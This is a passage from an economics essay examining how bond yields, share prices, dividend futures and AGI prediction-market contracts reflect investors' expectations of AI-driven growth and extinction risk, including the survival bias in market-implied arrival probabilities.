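The argument so far assumes that people who fear extinction save less. Nobody has observed a whole population come to believe that it will go extinct, so most of the evidence is about individuals who learn that they will live longer or die sooner than they had thought.

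Chow and colleagues review several such studies. Baranov and Kohler (2018) compared parts of Malawi that received a new AIDS treatment at different times, and found that people whose life expectancy rose saved more and spent more on education. Ciancio and colleagues (2020), also in Malawi, changed only what people believed. They gave accurate information to villagers who were too pessimistic about their chances of survival, and those villagers then invested more in farming and livestock. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) studied people with the gene for Huntington's disease, who live to around 60. Those who found out early were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

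These findings support the direction of the effect, and two of them rest on something close to an experiment. But they concern investments such as college and cattle rather than government bonds, and a few thousand villagers saving more doesn't move an economy's interest rate. An individual's death also differs from extinction. A person who expects to die at 60 may still save for their children, which is why Halperin adds the condition that savers don't want to leave a bequest. Extinction would kill the children too, so the risk of it should discourage saving more than an equal risk of individual death. But people tend to believe a genetic test, and they may not believe a warning about AI as readily.

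Fear of nuclear war is a closer parallel because people shared it. Researchers can compare that fear with saving using Cold War surveys, but the results are hard to use. The 2023 draft reports that in the United States, greater fear was associated with higher saving, both among 431 people surveyed in 1990 and over the course of the Cold War, while across 19 mostly rich countries it was associated with lower saving. The American results, as reported, contradict the theory, but Chow and colleagues present them as tentative support for it, so the draft may have the sign wrong. In any case, these are only correlations, and many people who feared a nuclear war may have expected to survive it, which would have given them good reason to save.

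A commenter on the 2023 essay doubted that people would behave as the theory requires, and thought that doing so would be a poor strategy. Card players who are losing "play to their outs", which means they assume that the next cards will save them, because their choices don't matter otherwise. By the same logic, a person facing doom should assume survival and keep saving.

The card-game analogy fails because people value what they consume along the way, not only the final result. Suppose someone has $100 to divide between now and later, with γ at 1, no impatience and no interest to earn. If survival is certain, they spend $50 now. If the chance of survival is 90%, they spend about $53, and if it is 50%, they spend about $67 and save the rest. The commenter is therefore right that saving remains sensible, but it becomes less attractive, which pushes interest rates up. Only someone who gives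 no weight to the present, perhaps out of concern for a family line or a cause, would leave their saving unchanged.

*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* (EMH stands for "efficient market hypothesis") accepts that investors who expect AI soon will consume more, but objects that there are too few of them. It argues that they can't get rich by betting on AI, because a bet ties up their money until they are dead or too rich for the winnings to matter. The sensible response, it says, is to spend more, but no individual can spend enough to move the interest rate.

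When γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 1, the bond price depends on the average of people's estimates of survival, weighted by their current spending. Suppose that people responsible for 2% of all spending put the chance of extinction within ten years at 50%, and everyone else puts it at zero. The weighted average is 1%, which raises the ten-year interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points. Even if those 2% know far more about AI than everyone else, their estimates get no extra weight in the interest rate.

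Chow and colleagues argue that the risk of extinction can raise interest rates even if most households never think about it, as long as financial markets look ahead. They agree that rates wouldn't react if everyone were short-sighted, but they cite a model by Dupraz, Le Bihan and Matheron (2022) that combines short-sighted consumers with far-sighted markets.

The reply works better for growth than for extinction. A trader who foresees a boom can expect rates to rise when it arrives, because even short-sighted households will notice that they are richer and spend more. A trader who foresees extinction profits only if other people become afraid while there is still time to spend the money. If households keep saving as usual until extinction, a bet on higher rates loses money every year.

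### How AI could lower rates while the economy grows

In Maresca's model, AI speeds up economic growth and lowers interest rates. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes an economy where AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. The return on safe bonds falls to near zero, while the extra return investors get for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

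The explanation is that growth doesn't reach everyone. Some people live on their wages and can't buy risky assets. They expect AI to take away much of their income, so they save more, which Maresca calls "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power" (quoted from the paper in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*). They can put the money only in safe bonds, so they bid up the price. In the yield formula, g is the consumption growth of the people who buy bonds, not of the whole economy. With impatience at 1% and γ at 2, the real rate falls to zero if those people's consumption declines by just half a percent a year, however fast everyone else gets rich.

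*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had reached the opposite result a year earlier. In its model, each household's share of future AI labour depends on how much wealth it owns when the technology arrives. Households compete to accumulate wealth beforehand, which raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. Maresca writes that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". A large part of the difference between them is whether ordinary savers can buy a stake in AI. Many people own no shares, which counts in favour of the newer model, but its result of a zero interest rate alongside 11% growth also depends on how completely those people are excluded from owning AI.

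Uncertainty can keep rates low even if the gains are widely shared. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) start from the $380 billion that the five largest US technology companies invested in 2025. That investment could bankrupt the companies unless their profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter infer that expected economic growth is high but also very uncertain. In the yield formula, higher expected growth raises the yield, and the uncertainty offsets part of that increase.

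A low real interest rate is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that people see little risk of extinction. Suppose wage earners' fear of losing their income lowers the rate by two percentage points and fear of extinction raises it by two. The rate would not change, even though the two points added by fear of extinction correspond to an 18% chance of extinction within ten years.

### How much fear a 3% yield leaves room for

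Interest rates still put a rough upper limit on the probability of extinction that savers expect. At the ten-year real yield of 2.95%, β^h × s × m is about 0.75. If savers are at all impatient and expect to be no poorer than today, neither β^h nor m should exceed 1, at least when uncertainty is small. Then s is at least about 0.75, so savers put the chance of extinction within the decade at no more than about 25%. Any growth they expect lowers this limit. With growth of 1% a year and no impatience, it is about 17% if γ is 1 and 9% if γ is 2.

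The ceiling could be too low. Halperin notes that real rates were deeply negative during the Covid recession, when a claim to $100 of future goods cost more than $100. The probability of survival cannot exceed 1, so something else, such as precautionary saving or central bank policy, must have been raising bond prices. The same may be true now. If savers value consumption in ten years at 20% more than consumption today, perhaps because they expect AI to take their jobs, the ceiling rises from 25% to about 37%.

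Halperin similarly concedes that the prospect of 30% annual growth would be unmistakable in interest rates, but the prospect of 5% would be hard to detect. Rates also provide ambiguous evidence about whether people expect extinction. Today's yields are hard to reconcile with a public that mostly expects to be dead within ten years, but they are compatible with one that sees a 10% chance of it.

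## What stock prices say about growth if humanity survives

High share prices are only indirect evidence that investors expect growth. Shareholders do better when companies do, but a share price also depends on how heavily buyers discount future profits and on who ends up with the gains from growth.

### Why faster growth can lower share prices

Take a share whose dividends grow at a steady rate g forever, and whose buyers want a return of r, including something extra for risk. Its *price-dividend ratio*, the price divided by the current yearly dividend, is

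P/D = 1 / (r − g)

*Stock gyrations* (Cochrane 2018) shows how sensitive the price-dividend ratio is to expected growth. American shares then cost about 40 times their dividends, which means that r − g, the return investors required minus the dividend growth they expected, was about 2.5%. If buyers came to expect half a percentage point more growth and nothing else changed, the ratio would rise to about 50.

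But the interest rate would change too. Each extra point of expected growth adds one point to g and about γ points to r, because people who expect to be richer want to save less. The next table assumes impatience of 1%, an extra return of 2% for risk, and dividends that grow as fast as consumption.

| γ | P/D if growth is 2% | P/D if growth is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 67 |
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 20 | 17 |

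Faster growth doesn't change the ratio if γ is 1, but it lowers share prices if γ is above 1, which Cochrane thinks is more likely.

In the usual formula, γ sets both people's aversion to risk and, through its inverse 1/γ, their *intertemporal elasticity of substitution*, which is their willingness to shift consumption from one year to another. When the elasticity is high, a small rise in interest rates is enough to keep people saving for years when they will already be rich, so the larger dividends outweigh the heavier discounting and share prices rise. When it is low, rates must rise so much that share prices fall.

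Chow and colleagues note that macroeconomists often set this elasticity below one and finance researchers above one. Growth lowers share prices when the elasticity is below one, but their 2023 draft and their essay *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* both say above one. The draft's own example is correct. It cites an estimate of 0.1, based on mortgages, and concludes that good news about growth would make shares fall sharply.

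AI companies' dividends might grow much faster than the economy, and they would have to for a boom to raise the companies' share prices. If γ is 2 and consumption doubles, each unit of dividend is worth a quarter as much, so a company's dividend has to more than quadruple to raise its share price.

One way to avoid the problem of the discount rate is to compare shares with other shares. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* proposed measuring semiconductor companies against the whole stock market, since a higher interest rate hurts both. Another reader argued that professional traders have better reasons to get such comparisons right than to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%, because their clients reward them for picking the share that will do better, not for estimating that risk.

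That seems a good reason to trust relative share prices more than interest rates as forecasts of AI profits. It is a weaker reason to trust them as forecasts of growth, because one company can prosper at the expense of others. A third commenter also pointed out that there is no price for Nvidia in a world without AI to compare with its actual price.

### Fear of extinction works like impatience

A price-dividend ratio compares future dividends, which people may not live to collect, with one they have already received, so the chance of survival doesn't cancel out. At a ratio of 33, the discount rate minus dividend growth (r − g) is 3%. An extinction hazard of 1% a year, equally likely in good futures and bad ones, raises the difference to 4% and lowers the ratio to 25.

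Such a hazard affects prices in the same way as extra impatience. Gormsen and Lazarus (2025), in *Equity Duration and Interest Rates*, call this kind of change a pure discounting shock, and use professional forecasts and option prices to separate it from changes in expected growth and uncertainty. Across the G7 countries, the total fall in long-run real interest rates since 1990 explains none of the differences in how share valuations changed, but the part due to pure discounting explains about 80%. Seven countries are a small sample, but yearly American data show a similar pattern. Share prices react strongly to pure discounting and hardly at all to interest-rate changes that come from expected growth, which is consistent with larger dividends and heavier discounting roughly offsetting each other.

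Share and bond prices together may therefore help an observer tell whether fear of extinction or hope of growth has raised real rates, which bond prices alone cannot show. Gormsen and Lazarus estimate that a one-point rise in rates from pure discounting lowers American share prices by about 20%, and they think the true figure is probably higher. If fear of extinction raised real rates by a point, shares should fall by at least that much, while a similar rise caused by hopes of growth should leave the average share price roughly unchanged. An observer still couldn't tell fear of extinction from ordinary impatience. And if the futures with AI booms are also the dangerous ones, investors' growth expectations for the futures in which humanity survives would change along with the hazard.

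### Claims on a single year's dividends

The chance of survival does cancel if a trader buys the dividends of one year instead of the whole share. Exchanges list *dividend futures*, contracts on the dividends that the companies in a stock index will pay in a given calendar year. The buyer agrees on a price now, but pays it and receives the value of the dividends on the same later date, once the dividends are known. The futures price therefore equals today's price of a claim to those dividends divided by today's price of a bond that pays $1 on that date. Andrews and Farboodi proved that the probability of a terminal state cancels out of this kind of ratio.

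Suppose a claim to an index's 2036 dividends costs $60 today and a bond paying $1 in 2036 costs $0.75. The futures price is then $60 divided by 0.75, or $80. If investors come to see a 10% chance of extinction before 2036, and that risk is unrelated to how well companies do, the claim falls to $54 and the bond to $0.675, but the futures price is still $80. The claim's price-dividend ratio does change. If the index paid $70 in dividends over the past year, the ratio falls from 0.86 to 0.77.

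The $80 reflects both the dividends investors expect if they survive and how much they value money in each surviving future. In the earlier invented economy with certain survival, the share's average payoff is 1.9, but it trades for only 1.53 bonds because people value money half as much in the boom. Someone who read that ratio as a forecast would expect an average payoff of 1.53 and miss about 40% of the expected gain over a normal year's payoff of 1.

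Dividend futures are also of limited use to anyone interested in AI, because they seldom extend more than about ten years ahead and many young technology companies pay no dividends that soon.

### Shares as insurance against AI

Investors may also pay a lot for AI shares as insurance against a singularity that makes them poorer, as the household does in Chen's April 2026 model. The household can buy any publicly traded share, but it can't buy the founders' stakes and private companies whose owners take most of the gains.

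In an ordinary year everyone's consumption grows by 2%, and AI companies pay 15% of all public dividends. A singularity raises total dividends by half, and AI companies then pay 32% of them. Their dividends are 3.2 times as large as they would otherwise have been, and other companies' are 1.2 times as large. The poorer household also values each unit about 3.2 times as much as before. The two effects multiply, so the dividend on an AI share is worth about ten times as much to the household after a singularity as in an ordinary year, and the dividend on another share about four times as much.

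Chen gives the risk of extinction as the fraction of singularities that are fatal, not as a yearly probability. If a singularity has a 0.5% chance each year and one in five is fatal, the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1%. The next table gives the resulting price-dividend ratios, with AI shares before the slash and other shares after it.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | None fatal | 5% fatal | 10% fatal | 20% fatal |
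|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 / 9.8 | 10.4 / 9.8 | 10.3 / 9.7 | 10.2 / 9.7 |
| 0.2% | 11.5 / 10.1 | 11.4 / 10.0 | 11.3 / 10.0 | 11.0 / 9.9 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 / 11.1 | 15.0 / 11.0 | 14.6 / 10.8 | 13.8 / 10.6 |
| 0.8% | 21.2 / 12.3 | 20.2 / 12.1 | 19.2 / 11.8 | 17.4 / 11.4 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 / 13.3 | 24.8 / 12.9 | 23.2 / 12.6 | 20.5 / 12.0 |

In the 0.5% row, AI shares cost 40% more per unit of dividend than other shares if no singularity is fatal, and 30% more if a fifth of singularities are fatal. The gap narrows because AI shares are most useful as insurance in a singularity, and investors can't benefit from that insurance if the singularity kills them.

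A calculation with the same model confirms that this is almost entirely a composition effect. In the bottom row, where a fifth of singularities are fatal, the chance of extinction is 0.2% a year. If that risk came instead from something unrelated to AI, such as an asteroid, AI shares would trade at 25.4 times dividends and other shares at 12.9. The ratio between them would fall from 2.00 to 1.97, because AI dividends lie further in the future on average. When the same risk comes from singularities, the ratio falls to 1.71.

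Who receives the gains matters even more. If the household kept its full share of consumption after a singularity, it would become 50% richer and value each extra unit of consumption only a fifth as much. With a 1% yearly chance of a non-fatal singularity, AI shares would then trade at 9.1 times dividends and other shares at 8.8, compared with 9.5 for all shares if there were no chance of a singularity. The prospect of dividends more than tripling would therefore make AI shares slightly cheaper if ordinary investors shared in the boom, but nearly three times as expensive if they lost out.

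The distribution of gains can also lower share prices. In Maresca's model of low interest rates, described on Marginal Revolution, investors want an extra return of more than 20% to hold shares. Even if dividends grew with the economy at 11% a year, share prices under the simple formula would be at most about 11 times dividends.

Chen calls the magnitudes "broadly suggestive", which seems generous. Chen supports this by noting that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but part of that difference in price growth comes from faster profit growth rather than higher prices relative to dividends. The levels don't match either, since the highest price-dividend ratio in the table is 26.5, whereas the S&P 500 traded at about 94 times dividends in May 2026. The model is a good reason not to take an expensive AI share as a sign of optimism, but it can't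 be used to estimate the chance of a singularity from today's prices.

### What companies' spending implies about growth

Wachter and Wachter look at what technology companies spend as well as what investors pay for them. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The forecast for 2026 is $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter's own estimate for 2027 is $1.09 trillion.

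To turn these figures into expected productivity, they reason that if AI equipment becomes x times as productive, it becomes profitable to own x times as much of it. They put the companies' stock of equipment before the boom at $620 billion and assume that a quarter of it wears out each year. The companies' spending from 2024 through 2027, about $2.45 trillion, covers both the expansion and the replacements if x is about 2.7.

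A jump of that size in a sector that makes up 3% of the economy adds only about 5% to total output by 2030. To allow for larger gains, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. One extra jump would raise the gain to 20%, and two would raise it to 58%. The average over the possible outcomes is about 26%. Only the first 5% comes from the spending data, because they chose the 50% chance to represent the greatest possible uncertainty.

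Share prices at 94 times dividends imply that r, the return investors require, exceeds g, the expected growth rate of dividends, by 1.06 percentage points. The estimate of r is about 8%, which is the 2.7% yield on thirty-year TIPS plus 5% for the risk of shares, rounded up. Investors must then expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year, after inflation, for a very long time.

That number is less certain than the 2.7. If investors want an extra 3% for risk rather than 5%, the implied growth drops to 5%. The dividend yield also leaves out the money companies return to shareholders by buying back their own shares. If buybacks came to another 1.5% of the market's value each year, total payouts would need to grow at about 5.4%.

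The paper also has an internal tension. To calculate AI's effect on interest rates, Wachter and Wachter set the intertemporal elasticity of substitution to one. The required return then rises exactly as much as growth does, so a claim to all of the economy's consumption costs 49.5 times current consumption whether AI does nothing or takes over the economy. In such an economy, a high valuation is not evidence of high growth.

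Wachter and Wachter's model does not include extinction, but their calculation partly accounts for it. If bond buyers fear extinction, the 2.7% yield already compensates them for that risk. The calculation bases r on this yield, so the 7% is growth in futures where people survive. If the chance of extinction were 1% a year, average growth across all futures, including those in which dividends stop, would be closer to 6%.

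The adjustment works only if the hazard is as likely in normal years as in booms. Wachter and Wachter get their 7% from a 4% yearly chance of a jump that multiplies AI productivity by 2.7. Investors who put the yearly chance of a jump at 5%, but expected one jump in five to kill everyone, would also see a 4% chance of a jump they survive. At the same bond yield, they would pay the same for shares, even though they thought a jump was more likely and were much more afraid of AI.

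### Is investment conditional on survival?

A data centre earns money only if people are around to pay for its services, so its return is conditional on survival, like a dividend. But the company pays for the building and chips now, whether or not humanity survives. Fear of extinction should therefore reduce investment, just as it should lower the price-dividend ratio.

The reduction is small because AI equipment doesn't last long. In Wachter and Wachter's formula, a company keeps adding equipment until the last piece earns enough to cover a 15% required return plus the 25% that wears out each year. Adding an extinction hazard of 1% a year lowers the desired amount of equipment by about 4%, and even a hazard of 10% a year would lower it by only a third. If managers had become aware of a 1% hazard after 2022, AI productivity would have to rise by a factor of 2.8 instead of 2.7 to justify their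 spending. A hazard they already expected in 2022 would not change the estimate, because it would have held down investment before the boom too.

Investment data are therefore better than share prices for finding out how useful companies expect AI to be over the next few years, but nearly useless for finding out whether they expect to survive it. The data may also exaggerate how useful companies expect AI to be. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that in a race where the winner takes most of the market, every company may invest as if it were going to win. Companies in such a race may also keep investing even if they fear AI, because a manager who expects rivals to build dangerous systems anyway can't make the company's investors much safer by spending less.

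### What a high AI share price supports

A hypothetical AI company will be worth $15 trillion, after discounting for the wait, if AI transforms the economy, people survive and shareholders keep the profits. Otherwise it will be worth nothing. If its buyers value money equally in every future where people survive, a price of $1.5 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth at its offering, means they see a 10% chance of the $15 trillion outcome.

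The price is then good evidence that the buyers take transformative AI seriously, since they must think it has at least a 10% chance of arriving. It isn't evidence that they think AI is safe. They may believe that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving and will certainly go well, or that it has a 40% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 75% chance of killing everyone. The price rules out only an extinction risk above 90%.

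Fear of losing the profits, rather than of dying, could also explain part of the gap between 10% and 40%. Chow and colleagues think a government might well nationalise a company that had built transformative AI, and some AI companies might promise to give away profits above a certain level. A shareholder who expects either will pay less for the shares, however safe the technology is.

Even the 10% minimum depends on how buyers expect a boom to affect them. If it would leave them poorer, as in Chen's model, they might value money three times as much in the boom, and a 3% chance of one would justify the price. If they expected the boom to double their own consumption and γ is 2, they would value money a quarter as much, and they would have to put the chance at 40%.

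## How market prices can make AI look further away than investors believe

Suppose an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 in twenty years if transformative AI has arrived by then. Dividing its price by the price of a bond that pays $1 on the same date gives an apparent market probability of arrival. This number leaves out the futures where AI arrives and kills investors before they can collect, so anyone who treats it as the full probability will think investors expect AI later than they do.

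### Arrival among the futures that people survive

Let p be the probability investors give to AI arriving before the payment date, and let d be the probability that AI, once it arrives, kills everyone before that date. For now, assume that nothing else can cause extinction and that a dollar is worth the same in every survival state.

If p and d are both 0.5, AI arrives in 50 of 100 equally likely futures and kills everyone in 25 of them. People survive in the remaining 75 futures, and AI has arrived in 25 of these. The contract is therefore worth a third as much as the bond, even though investors think AI has a 50% chance of arriving.

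Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability once a condition holds, gives the general result:

P(arrival | survival) = P(arrival) × P(survival | arrival) / P(survival) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The denominator, 1 − pd, is the probability of survival, because the only way to die is for AI to arrive and be fatal. With p at 0.5, the probability that AI arrives given survival is 0.47 if d is 0.1, 0.33 if d is 0.5, and 0.09 if d is 0.9.

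The formula is easier to remember in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Counting only the outcomes that investors survive multiplies the odds of AI arriving by 1 − d, where d is the chance that its arrival is fatal. Even odds become 1 to 2 if d is 50%, and 1 to 10 if d is 90%.

The composition effect also makes AI look further away than investors believe, but prices are badly misleading only if investors think AI will probably kill them. If they see a 50% chance that AI arrives by a given date, and a 10% chance that it kills them if it does, prices will imply about a 47% chance of arrival by that date.

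### When a dollar buys less happiness after AI arrives

A second distortion works in the same direction if AI makes investors rich. Let m be the value of a dollar in a future where AI has arrived and people have survived, relative to its value in a future without AI. The probability implied by the price is then

q = p(1 − d)m / (p(1 − d)m + 1 − p)

If p and d are 0.5 and m is 0.2, q is 0.09. With the same p, q is also 0.09 if d is 0.9 and a dollar keeps its full value (m = 1), because (1 − d)m is 0.1 in both cases.

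If γ is 2, an m of 0.2 means that people are only about 2.2 times as rich with AI as without it. If γ is 1, they are five times as rich. In this example, the fall in the value of money lowers the implied probability more than the risk of extinction does. An m of 0.2 alone would lower it from 50% to 17%, whereas the extinction risk alone lowers it to 33%.

### A timeline that loses its early arrivals

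If investors think AI is more dangerous when it comes soon, perhaps because nobody will have had time to make it safe, prices also distort the relative odds of different arrival dates. The next table assumes that every contract pays at the end of the second decade and that a dollar is worth the same in every future where the financial system survives.

| Arrival of transformative AI | Investors' probability | Fatal before payment | Probability of arriving then and surviving | Probability given survival |
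|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decade | 0.5 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Second decade | 0.2 | 30% | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Later or never | 0.3 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.47 |

People survive in 64% of these futures, and dividing each entry in the fourth column by 0.64 gives the last column. Investors believe there is a 50% chance that AI arrives by the end of the first decade. The prices imply only a 31% chance by then, and the implied chance reaches 50% after about 18 and a half years if arrivals in the second decade are evenly spread. An observer relying on these prices would conclude that AI is nearly twice as far away as investors believe.

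If AI also halves the value of a dollar, the prices imply a 36% chance that it arrives within twenty years, although investors believe the chance is 70%. The implied median arrival date is then more than twenty years away, or doesn't exist if the implied probability never reaches 50%.

A similar problem affects the signs that *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) suggests looking for in asset prices. According to the paper, if investors expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person, companies that own it or supply its makers should be expensive, and companies it could replace should be cheap. Both signs could be faint in a market where most investors expect AGI within ten years but also expect it to kill them.

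The paper's other sign, high interest rates, is much less affected by this problem, because expecting either fatal AI or a safe boom pushes rates up. Chow and colleagues ran their model with a 2% yearly chance of transformative AI until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% after that. The thirty-year real rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no prospect of AI. It rose only from 5.8% when no arrivals were fatal to 6.3% when all were.

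An observer who trusted the rest of that model could therefore estimate when investors expect AI without knowing how dangerous they think it is. But the model is hard to trust that far. Even with no AI, its rate was 1.2 points above the actual rate of 1.6%, which is more than the 1.1 points added by a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Chow and colleagues attribute the excess to the model's simplicity and rely on the differences it predicts rather than the level.

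### When the bias disappears or changes direction

Only deaths before the payment date count towards d. Suppose that, in the timeline above, half of the deaths that follow a first-decade arrival come in the second decade. For a contract that pays at the end of the first decade, d is then 30% rather than 60%, and the price implies a 41% chance of arrival. If all the deaths come after the first decade, the price implies the same 50% chance that investors believe.

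Extinction can also come from something other than AI. If e is the chance that people die out before the payment date in a future where AI has not arrived, the odds implied by the price are

q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × (1 − d)m / (1 − e)

When the danger is unrelated to AI's arrival, as with an asteroid, d equals e and the two cancel. When the danger is greater without AI, as with a plague that only AI could stop, the price makes AI look closer than investors believe. For example, if p is 50%, d is 10%, e is 30% and m is 1, the price implies a probability of 56% rather than 50%.

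The bias can also reverse if AI is more dangerous when it comes late. An investor might fear that a later system would have far more computing power available and spread faster. If the arrival probabilities stay as in the table, but 10% of first-decade arrivals and 60% of second-decade arrivals are fatal, the probability of a first-decade arrival given survival is 54%. The median then comes slightly early, after a little over nine years.

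Finally, m can be above 1. In Chen's model of a singularity that leaves ordinary households poorer, a dollar becomes about 3.2 times as valuable to them. With p and d at 0.5, the price would then imply a 62% chance of arrival, even with an even chance that AI kills everyone. Without knowing whether investors expect to gain or lose from AI, an observer can't tell whether to adjust the implied probability up or down.

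### Why the correction needs a number from outside the market

Solving the formula for p turns a price-implied probability q back into a belief:

p = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − d)m)

If m is 1, this simplifies to p = q / (1 − d(1 − q)). The next table gives the corrected probability for that case, again assuming that only AI can cause extinction.

| Price-implied probability | d = 15% | d = 50% | d = 90% |
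|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 18% | 53% |
| 30% | 34% | 46% | 81% |
| 50% | 54% | 67% | 91% |

When a price implies a 10% chance of AI arriving, investors' actual estimate could be anywhere from 10%, if they see no danger, to 53%, if they think nine in ten arrivals would be fatal. Contracts for other arrival dates wouldn't narrow this range, because each date has its own unknown probability of arrival (p) and of that arrival being fatal (d).

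Chow and colleagues took their d from outside the market. They used 15%, a charitable fund's median estimate of the chance that transformative AI would not share human goals, and assumed that everyone would die in that case. The fund was the FTX Future Fund. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 168 people collectively put the chance that humans are extinct five years after AGI at 1%. More discussion may not narrow such gaps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of structured debate.

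For most prices, though, the choice between 1% and 15% hardly matters. A price-implied 30% becomes 30.2% at 1% and 33.5% at 15%. The value of money matters more. Metaculus forecasters expect world output to be growing by about 7.4% a year five years after AGI. If consumption grew that fast for all five years, people would end up 23% richer than with 3% growth, and m would be about 0.66 with γ at 2. With that m and a d of 1%, the 30% becomes 40%.

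The d in the formula also has to be the traders' own estimate. An AI researcher who thinks half of arrivals would be fatal may be right, but if the traders have never worried about it, the price contains no discount for extinction. Using the researcher's figure would then give 46% when the traders actually believe 30%.

### Contracts that pay on the word "AGI"

Traders can already bet on when AGI will arrive. One contract from the prediction market Kalshi, listed in the Solflare cryptocurrency wallet as *When will any company achieve AGI?*, pays if a company officially announces before a deadline that it has achieved AGI, even if nobody has tested the system. The announcement must use that term or spell it out, and phrases such as "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" don't count. At least two business news outlets from a set list must have covered the company, and Kalshi checks the outcome against US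 securities filings and major news organisations.

A second contract, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, pays if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI, and OpenAI is the only source used to decide the outcome. The latest available prices are several months old.

| Deadline | Any company (June 2026) | OpenAI (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | – | 15% |
| Before 2028 | – | 26% |
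| Before 2029 | 64% | – |
| Before 2030 | 71% | 44% |
| Before 2031 | 73% | – |

If the Yes and No sides of each of these contracts pay on the same date, the formulas above apply without a bond price. Even then, a d of 15% would raise the 73% only to 76%.

The true correction is probably even smaller. If the exchange pays Yes holders soon after the announcement, only deaths in the days or weeks between the announcement and the payment count. A company could also declare AGI for marketing reasons without making anyone richer, while wages and prices carried on as before, so there is little reason to set m far from 1.

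The contracts avoid most of the survival bias, but largely because they track what companies say. A trader could be sure that some company will announce AGI by 2030 and still think transformative AI is decades away. A system could also transform the economy, or kill everyone, without any company calling it AGI.

The prices for later deadlines look odd because they imply that an announcement becomes less likely after 2028. From June 2026 to the end of 2028, the implied chance of an announcement is roughly one in three each year, given none before. It falls to 19% for 2029 and 7% for 2030. For fear of extinction to explain the last drop, traders who thought an announcement as likely in 2030 as in 2029 would have to believe that about 70% of announcements in 2030 would be followed by everyone's death before the contract paid. It seems much more likely that traders expect companies to claim AGI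 soon or not at all, or that few people trade the later dates carefully.

Long waits also make these prices less reliable as forecasts, because a bet ties up money until the contract pays. Suppose all traders think an event has a 50% chance, payment is four years away, the exchange pays no interest, and they could earn 5% a year elsewhere. A dollar in four years is worth 82 cents to them now, so they will pay at most 41 cents for either side. On an exchange where a Yes and a No together always cost $1, they would buy Yes only below 41 cents and No only when Yes costs more than 59 cents. At any price in between, none of them would want to trade, so the price could stay where it was. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) considers paying interest on open positions as a remedy, which would close that gap if the rate matched what traders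 could earn elsewhere.

A market with few traders is also easier to manipulate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that people with a stake in AI companies may have reasons to distort prices to influence what the public believes about timelines. A company can even decide the outcome of the announcement contracts itself. The rules for the any-company contract forbid trading by anyone with important non-public information, which limits cheating but also excludes the people who know most about what the companies plan to say.

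### Forecasts that pay no money

Metaculus asks a more demanding question about when general AI will arrive. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary of the criteria, a single system must show general robotic abilities, do well on a set of knowledge tests and pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast was November 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The median for a weaker version of general AI was September 2027.

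The real-money contract, at 73% before 2031, therefore implies an earlier date than the unpaid forecasters' median for the demanding question. Survival bias would make the contract imply a later date, so the difference in definitions must have a larger effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly argues that expert surveys probably give later dates than prediction markets because the surveys define AGI broadly and the markets use narrow targets.

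The Information found the opposite pattern when it compared prediction sites. Prices on Kalshi and Polymarket, which use real money, implied an 11–15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year, while traders on Manifold, which uses play money, thought AGI was as likely to come after 2036 as before. But the first question was about an announcement by one company and the second was about AGI itself, so the comparison can't show what difference real money makes.

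Without money at stake, m drops out, because points on a forecasting site don't lose their value when people get rich, but d can still have an effect. Suppose a forecaster wants to minimize expected squared error but cares about the score only if they are alive to see it. If p and d are both 0.5 and the site scores everyone at the end, their best forecast is 33%, the same as a market would give. A forecaster who tries to be honest will say 50%. Many people on these sites presumably try to be honest, which is an advantage over prices.

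A drawback of forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold is that nobody makes a fortune by correcting a mistake on them. Chow and colleagues say that the usual argument for market efficiency doesn't apply to these platforms, and Andrews and Farboodi expect Metaculus forecasts to react more slowly to news than financial markets. The forecasts still move a great deal over time. The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025. It was April 2033 in a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved a year later, and within months it was back in 2030.

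Unpaid forecasters can also underestimate AI progress, which is the same direction of error that survival bias would produce in market prices. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Everyone survived the period those predictions covered, so a late market-implied date may simply mean that investors are underestimating AI too.

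## Catastrophes in which some assets still pay

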